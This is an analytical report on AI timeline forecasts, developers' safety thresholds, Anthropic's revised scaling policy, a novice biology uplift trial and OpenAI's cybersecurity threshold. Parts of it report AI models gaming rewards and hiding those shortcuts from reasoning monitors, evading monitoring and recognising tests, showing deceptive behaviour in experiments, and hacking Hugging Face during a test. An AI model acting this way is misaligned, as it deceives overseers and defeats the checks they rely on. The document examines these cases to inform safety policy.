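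Results are available for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

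Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, since both did badly on some other subjects, such as the cost of green hydrogen. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A comparison limited to AI questions would be more relevant to AI risk, but four benchmarks are too few to show whose judgement about 2100 to trust.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 and overestimated public attention to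 AI. A funder can therefore put some trust in forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, though the two sides in 2023 found most such questions uninformative.

### How experts revised their views

FRI now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what these groups expect from AI and why. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level that people who answered both times expected:

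| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's importance halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters expected some milestones earlier than the experts did. For example, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Evidence about capabilities can therefore narrow disagreement quickly. However, these superforecasters were not the sceptics of 2023, and someone can rate AI's importance highly without expecting a catastrophe.

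The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, not 50%. Questions about the panel's own future opinion are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this kind after readers pointed out the error.

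Even this panel's forecast lagged behind AI progress. In the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also changed their minds quickly. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly, though they felt somewhat more confident in them. Their November forecast was a much larger change. Ord's forecast was still unchanged in July, before the evidence that changed the others' forecasts appeared.

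### Evidence that AI progress is speeding up

Much of that evidence came from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The finding was worth much more to them than to Mowshowitz, who had expected a substantial acceleration and made only minor changes to his forecast.

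Outsiders could not easily have found this out. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's best-known measure gave Claude Opus 4.6 a range of 5 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether progress had sped up. The later estimate relied partly on models that Anthropic had not released, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust the estimate without being able to examine all the reasons for it.

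In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest that the decline should have slowed.

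This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out, so it understates progress during the slow period before 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

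The cause of the acceleration matters more for timelines than the exact figure. If AI systems are making the discoveries that lower the loss, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Investment might not keep growing at the same rate. The loss also does not show when a particular ability will appear. OpenAI says it was not obvious in advance that new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would emerge at the levels where they did.

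A funder also has to decide whether the two METR analyses are independent evidence. In the two-programme example, a funder who starts with a credence of 0.4 in short timelines needs evidence about 1.7 times as likely under short timelines as under long ones to justify switching. Suppose each analysis is 1.5 times as likely under short timelines. If the analyses are independent, together they raise the credence to 0.60, which is enough to switch. If both reflect the same surge in investment across the industry, they may count as little more than one analysis, and the credence reaches only about 0.50, which is not enough.

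People can also agree on the measurements but disagree about what follows from them. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) noted that some people expected the automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic. Naam, who argues that forecasters overestimate AI's abilities in real work, uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released figures comparable to those from OpenAI and Google. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, however, concerns only Anthropic. A single set of measurements from all three companies could narrow this dispute within months.

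### Evidence about alignment

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why alignment difficulty is harder to settle. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

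Two people can therefore accept that the risk was low in July and still disagree about how hard alignment is. An argument based on limited capability also weakens with each stronger model, and METR's other work suggests that stronger models are arriving faster. To reassure people about those models, Anthropic would need evidence about the models' goals or about its ability to control them.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring report is therefore only weak evidence of alignment, because the same methods might have produced the same conclusion if the models were misaligned. The problem of a pessimistic scenario that looks optimistic thus already affects a leading developer's published report.

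After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Letting independent reviewers see more is therefore a way to improve the evidence without waiting for a new scientific method.

Methods for auditing alignment may get worse over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current ones to degrade further and models to become more aware of when they are being tested, according to the Free Press Journal. He also doubts that AI will help with alignment and monitoring soon enough to keep up with a full acceleration in pretraining. A funder who waits another year can reasonably expect to learn more about timelines, but by then models may be stronger and alignment tests less reliable, unless researchers have improved the tests.

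## Whether a trigger can be recognised when it is reached

An if-then commitment works only if people can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic wrote its if-then commitments into its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a frontier safety framework, which is an AI developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the protections they call for. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

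### The decision to activate ASL-3

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition has no figure like the 10% chance of success in Karnofsky's example, so testers have to decide what counts as significant.

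Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, was well below the threshold. But it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. Anthropic therefore decided to have the stronger protections ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. This gave the company time to find faults in the protections before they were needed.

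Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but activated the protections because it could no longer rule this out. In practice, the trigger was the lack of a convincing argument that the risk was low, which is a much easier condition to meet than the one in the definition.

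Such weak evidence was enough because the response imposed a fairly small burden. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Other safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. The classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and use some extra computing power. Anthropic could also switch the measures off, and said it might do so if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

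Those tests were still under way at the launch. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so checking a trigger of this kind is slowest when a decision is due.

### The zone of ambiguity

The question was still open nine months later, in February, when Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy. This version removed the company's commitment to pause and described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, and as Karnofsky had expected, such tests stopped being informative at that point. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either.

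Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Even a good plan is a long way from a working weapon, because the person still has to carry out the laboratory work.

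Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would also help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It now acknowledged that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A company can add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, but it is much harder to convince a rival or a legislature to accept large burdens for that reason.

Anthropic has been more definite about thresholds its models were far from reaching. WDBO reported that in September 2026 the company said its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

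In October, Google likewise wrote that it could not rule out that its model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for help with cyberattacks, for biological information, and for evading human oversight, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biological and chemical threats and for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The companies define their thresholds differently, so OpenAI's firmer wording need not mean it had better evidence. But cybersecurity is probably easier to judge than biological weapons, because testers can let a model attack real software and see whether it gets in. The nearest safe equivalent for biological weapons is a long experiment with people in a laboratory.

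### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic said it had supported an extensive laboratory trial whose results remained ambiguous, but it did not name the trial. The largest published trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs.

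Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in the general use of AI. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

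The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Rate the researchers had assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
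| Rate that experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

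This limits how far the result should change anyone's view. Suppose a person thought it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds. With the usual 5% rate of false positives, the chance of finding no significant difference is 95% if AI has no effect and 64% if it doubles the odds. Such a result raises the person's credence in "no effect" from 50% to only 60%. If the alternative were that AI tripled the odds, the credence would rise to 78%.

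The trial could not have shown whether a threshold like Karnofsky's 10% had been reached either, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The comparison is rough in any case, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks.

Other results from the trial were less reassuring. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model they added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A sceptic who cites the main measure and a worried reader who cites the intermediate steps would therefore both be reporting the study accurately.

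Tests on a computer gave a different result from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds. One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

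Lack of manual skill is probably not the whole reason the participants failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Better models might not help much if people failed because they lacked manual skill, but they would help if the cause was wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

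### When newer models arrive first

Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time every model they tested was at least six months old. Anthropic says its own trial was ambiguous because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that these studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

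Like the late signal in the two-programme example, a late trial leaves less time to act. It also describes a model that people may no longer be using, which matters more when the result is reassuring. If novices had done much better with mid-2025 models, the finding would still be alarming in 2026, because later models are unlikely to be worse at biology. But a finding that AI made no difference becomes less reassuring with every release. Slow trials are therefore better at confirming that a threshold has been passed than at showing that it has not, and a developer that wants to keep relying on reassuring results has to keep repeating the trials.

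The analysis of the old conversations suggests a method much faster than another eight-week laboratory trial. Researchers can ask each new model the questions that novices asked in one trial and check its answers. This would not show whether novices could follow the better advice, but a developer could use a sharp rise in accuracy to judge when a new trial was worth its cost.

### Where to set the threshold

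As long as tests are imperfect, a developer has to choose between more false alarms, where the trigger fires but the danger is absent, and more missed alarms, where the danger is present but the trigger does not fire. Lowering the score that sets off the trigger produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones.

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. On a test, safe models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, but the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so the groups overlap. Missing a dangerous model causes a loss of 20 units. The last two columns of the table give the average loss per model, first for a mild response, where a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, and then for a drastic one, where it causes a loss of 10.

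| Score that sets off the trigger | False alarms among safe models | Missed alarms among dangerous models | Loss, cheap response | Loss, drastic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2% | 0.50 | 4.55 |
| 55 | 31% | 7% | 0.41 | 2.91 |
| 60 | 16% | 16% | 0.46 | 1.75 |
| 65 | 7% | 31% | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| 70 | 2% | 50% | 1.02 | 1.20 |

The best trigger is a score of about 56 for the less drastic response and about 67 or 68 for the drastic one, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. Anthropic's 2025 decision fits the first case. Extra classifiers are a small burden compared with helping someone build a weapon, so "cannot rule it out" was a sensible trigger for adding them. It would be a poor trigger for halting development, unless the danger were so great that even a long halt would be a small loss by comparison, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

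The example also shows why a good internal trigger may not persuade anyone else. With the trigger at 55, about three quarters of alarms are false, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. The developer is right to respond to every alarm, even though a rival that hears of one would be right to think the model is probably safe.

A better test reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. If dangerous models scored 80 on average instead of 70, the lowest achievable loss with the cheap response would fall from 0.41 to about 0.18. A developer can compare this reduction, which is the better test's value per model, with the cost of building the test.

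### How training can spoil an indicator

Tests can also become less reliable. Many developers watch for misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is going to do, but training can change that.

In October 2026, Google reported that it had mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning in one training run. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

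Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that point to shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the frequency of those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was largely solved.

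That share is the proportion of shortcuts missed by someone who detects them only by reading the reasoning, and it more than tripled. Because shortcuts also seem to have become more common, the number that the reasoning does not mention may have risen about fourfold. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

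The same thing could happen with any trigger that developers also use as a training target. In the numerical example, if training lowered the average score of dangerous models from 70 to 60 without making them less dangerous, a trigger set at 55 would miss 31% of them instead of 7%. The table the developer had based its choice on would be out of date, and the developer could not tell this from the scores alone. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some indicators out of training. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

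That may not be enough. Mowshowitz suggests that indirect pressure during training is one reason monitoring of reasoning is becoming harder even at companies that follow this rule. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A developer may also lack the right test when it needs one. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a very strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, stronger than any current model's, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

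### Triggers that people would have written in 2020

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can easily decide that it has not, and then do the same with the next model. To prevent this, some people have proposed retroactive if-then commitments, in which companies ask which triggers they would have accepted several years ago and keep the promises they would have attached to those triggers.

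Supporters of a pause argue that in 2020 many people would have agreed that developers should pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, at least in experiments. Supporters conclude that companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on which protections are necessary and the companies have put them in place. They accept that some of the milestones are debatable, but argue that a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous.

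The early triggers may have been badly chosen. People in 2020 had never seen a system like today's, so they had to guess which abilities would accompany danger. Earlier guesses of this kind have done poorly, as Deep Blue's victory at chess showed. A trigger such as "the AI deceives someone" also doesn't specify how often, how skilfully or in what circumstances, so a weak model that lies clumsily in a contrived experiment would set it off.

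The dispute is partly about the strength of the evidence. Suppose someone in 2020 thought alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard, and that deceptive behaviour was four times as likely to appear if it was hard. After seeing that behaviour, they should be 80% confident that alignment is hard. Someone who calls the trigger badly chosen is claiming that the behaviour was almost as likely to appear if alignment was easy. Anthropic's success in nearly eliminating behaviour like blackmail gives this claim some independent support. But the claim is suspect if its only support is that the behaviour appeared and no catastrophe followed, because a trigger is supposed to be reached before the catastrophe.

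The retroactive argument has a similar weakness. Nobody signed these commitments in 2020, and people who write them today know which milestones AI has reached. They may remember the triggers that have fired and forget the ones that haven't. They also assume that people in 2020 would have agreed to a pause, when those people might have agreed only to more tests or stronger safeguards. Published commitments are a fairer test because they don't depend on anyone's memory. For example, Karnofsky listed the automation of AI research as a possible tripwire in 2024, and OpenAI now places a released model at the "High" level of its self-improvement threshold, though the two definitions may not match.

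Developers need some way to correct a bad trigger. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3* discusses what appears to be such a correction. Gemini 2.5 had reached one of Google's alert thresholds, Google then recalibrated the threshold to reflect real-world harm, and the more capable Gemini 3 did not reach it. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with an assessment he got from Gemini 3 itself, that the decision was "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". Outsiders could judge such a revision more easily if the developer published the new threshold, and its reasons for rejecting the old one, before testing the next model.

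## Whether organisations act when a trigger is reached

The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 were a fairly small burden. Its policy also contained a much more burdensome promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate protections were not ready. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, before the condition for stopping had been met.

### What Anthropic promised

The 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models were about to become too dangerous for its existing protections. The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

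The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

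Anthropic had also relaxed parts of the policy before. In October 2024 it replaced a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own with a checkpoint that called only for more tests and faster preparation. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and they may have been right, but each made the policy less demanding as models became more capable.

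### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| If AI systems can | Anthropic alone will | Every leading developer should |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
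| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than past pandemics | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Sabotage AI development in ways that make a later catastrophe likelier | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that its systems will not do so |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue security and alignment projects, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that states, its own staff and the AI itself could not cause a catastrophe |

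Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

Two kinds of document support the new policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic will grade its progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which estimates the overall risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. The policy requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

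Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic must match those competitors' protections before it continues.

The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A single secretive competitor is enough to suspend the second promise. If each competitor independently has a 70% chance of having strong protections and being able to prove it, the chance that all of them do is 34% with three competitors and 17% with five.

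Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it added that it might pause in other cases too. *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, the July version, says the company "would strongly consider pausing", which describes an intention but sets no trigger.

The revisions also repeatedly changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under the February version, a model would cross it by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) 3.1, issued in April, replaced this with a threshold that would be crossed if either models could substitute for all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI was progressing at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been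 far slower without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define.

METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That is close to the threshold in the April definition, and since the range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, the estimate could support a finding that the threshold had been crossed or that it had not. Under the present policy, crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to pause only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

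### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He says that if-then commitments were originally meant to make companies work urgently on protections, to test practices that lawmakers could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He never expected the policies to produce a long voluntary pause.

One of his main reasons for the change is that a disruptive response distorts the assessment meant to trigger it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that protections were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

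The earlier example of a test for dangerous models shows this pressure. The best trigger was a score of about 56 when the response was minor and between 67 and 68 when it was drastic. About 32% of dangerous models score between the two. A developer whose policy requires a drastic response at 56 has a strong incentive to explain away a score of 60. If it can report the danger without having to pause, it has less reason to play down the result, but the report protects people only if someone acts on it.

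Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic could not have put the next set of protections in place in time without pausing for what could be years or restricting its models almost as severely. The company's leaders considered it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required security against state-backed hackers. Staff could not plan towards such a goal, so they could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was distant.

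By contrast, he thinks the policy is why Anthropic's models became so hard to trick into helping with biological weapons. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster aiming for a personal record than for the world record. Rigid targets can also misdirect effort. He worries that the emphasis on preventing theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect less glamorous security work.

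His remaining argument is that pausing alone may not reduce the risk. Some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. Others would probably think Anthropic was raising a false alarm, as long as the evidence was ambiguous. He also thinks a company is more persuasive calling for a general slowdown when it is winning than when it has dropped out. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but isn't confident that anyone could specify them in advance.

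The incentive to play down risk is plausible whatever one thinks of Anthropic, though the evidence that it affected the company's work comes mainly from insiders. The claim about pauses is harder to assess because no leading developer has tried a long one. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against a commitment to pause as soon as the danger cannot be ruled out, because rivals and governments are least likely to be convinced of the danger at that point.

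### What a broken promise costs

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts much of this. He thinks Anthropic was not going to keep the promise, and that admitting this early was better than quietly breaking it when it fell due. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder even if keeping it would have been a mistake.

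Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some of them had dismissed critics who doubted this. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the original text and many employees' statements suggested a much firmer commitment than the company now makes. He calls this poor judgement and thinks the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

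Future coordination may suffer because people who enter a staged agreement accept less protection now in return for more later. A critic who would otherwise have demanded a pause or a law might accept continued development if the company promised to stop at a certain point. After February, that critic has reason to ask for the protection up front. Mowshowitz also points out that anger at broken promises deters companies from breaking voluntary commitments. If companies respond to the anger by making fewer commitments, they lose one of their few ways to bind themselves.

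He adds that Karnofsky's view of regulation counts against the change. Karnofsky finds that lawmakers are more willing to require practices that companies already follow. If so, a company that stops promising to pause makes a law requiring pauses less likely. Chris Painter of METR was concerned that without a threshold that forces a halt, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

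Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open change because they think using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They value the Risk Reports because these cover models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released.

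They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to others, while a report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies release would attract much less attention. Anthropic used to promise strong protections that it could weaken if rivals had none, and now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same. Eleven other companies have similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund fear that some will drop their promises without publishing more about their risks.

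They suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises about smaller things, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. Such promises would meet Karnofsky's test of being achievable, and would let outsiders see whether Anthropic keeps its word before anything more important depends on it.

### Why a promise can stop suiting the company that made it

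A company gets much of the benefit of a promise as soon as it makes one. Employees join, critics relax, and teams start preparing. By the time the promise falls due, the company has already had most of those benefits but still has to bear the burden of keeping it.

Suppose a developer immediately gains 3 units of benefit by promising to pause if a trigger is reached. There is a 20% chance that the trigger will be reached, and the developer would then lose 10 units by pausing. The expected loss is 2 units, so the promise is worth making. If the trigger is reached, though, the developer will compare the loss of 10 units from pausing with the loss from breaking its word. If it would lose only 4 units through broken trust, it will break the promise. Anyone who foresees this should not believe the promise, and the developer should not gain the 3 units.

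A promise would pass the same test if keeping it meant a loss of 3 instead of 10, which is the best argument for Karnofsky's achievable targets. But some dangers may require the response that means a loss of 10. In that case, either the penalty for breaking the promise has to rise above 10, or someone has to reduce the developer's loss from pausing. If every rival had to pause too, the developer would lose revenue but wouldn't fall behind. If that reduced its loss from 10 to 3, it would keep its promise even with a penalty of 4.

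The example treats Anthropic's change as self-interested, but a company that cares only about safety can face the same problem. It might sincerely promise to pause and later conclude, as Anthropic did, that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. Observers cannot easily tell that judgement from an excuse, because the company makes the same decision either way.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

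OpenAI made a similar promise, and a model reached the threshold that triggered it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels for several dangerous capabilities. Safeguards must be in place before release at the High level, and must also cover development at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

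The events of summer 2026 show how much of this response it carried out:

| Date | What happened | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical | It paused only the Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
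| 18 August | It announced that it would revise the framework | Its largest planned training run remained on hold |
| 28 August | It had new safety and security requirements in place | It restarted a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It concluded that Astra was Critical | It judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra | |

The threshold affected what OpenAI did. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its doubts within a day of forming them and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI accepted this extra computing and some delay.

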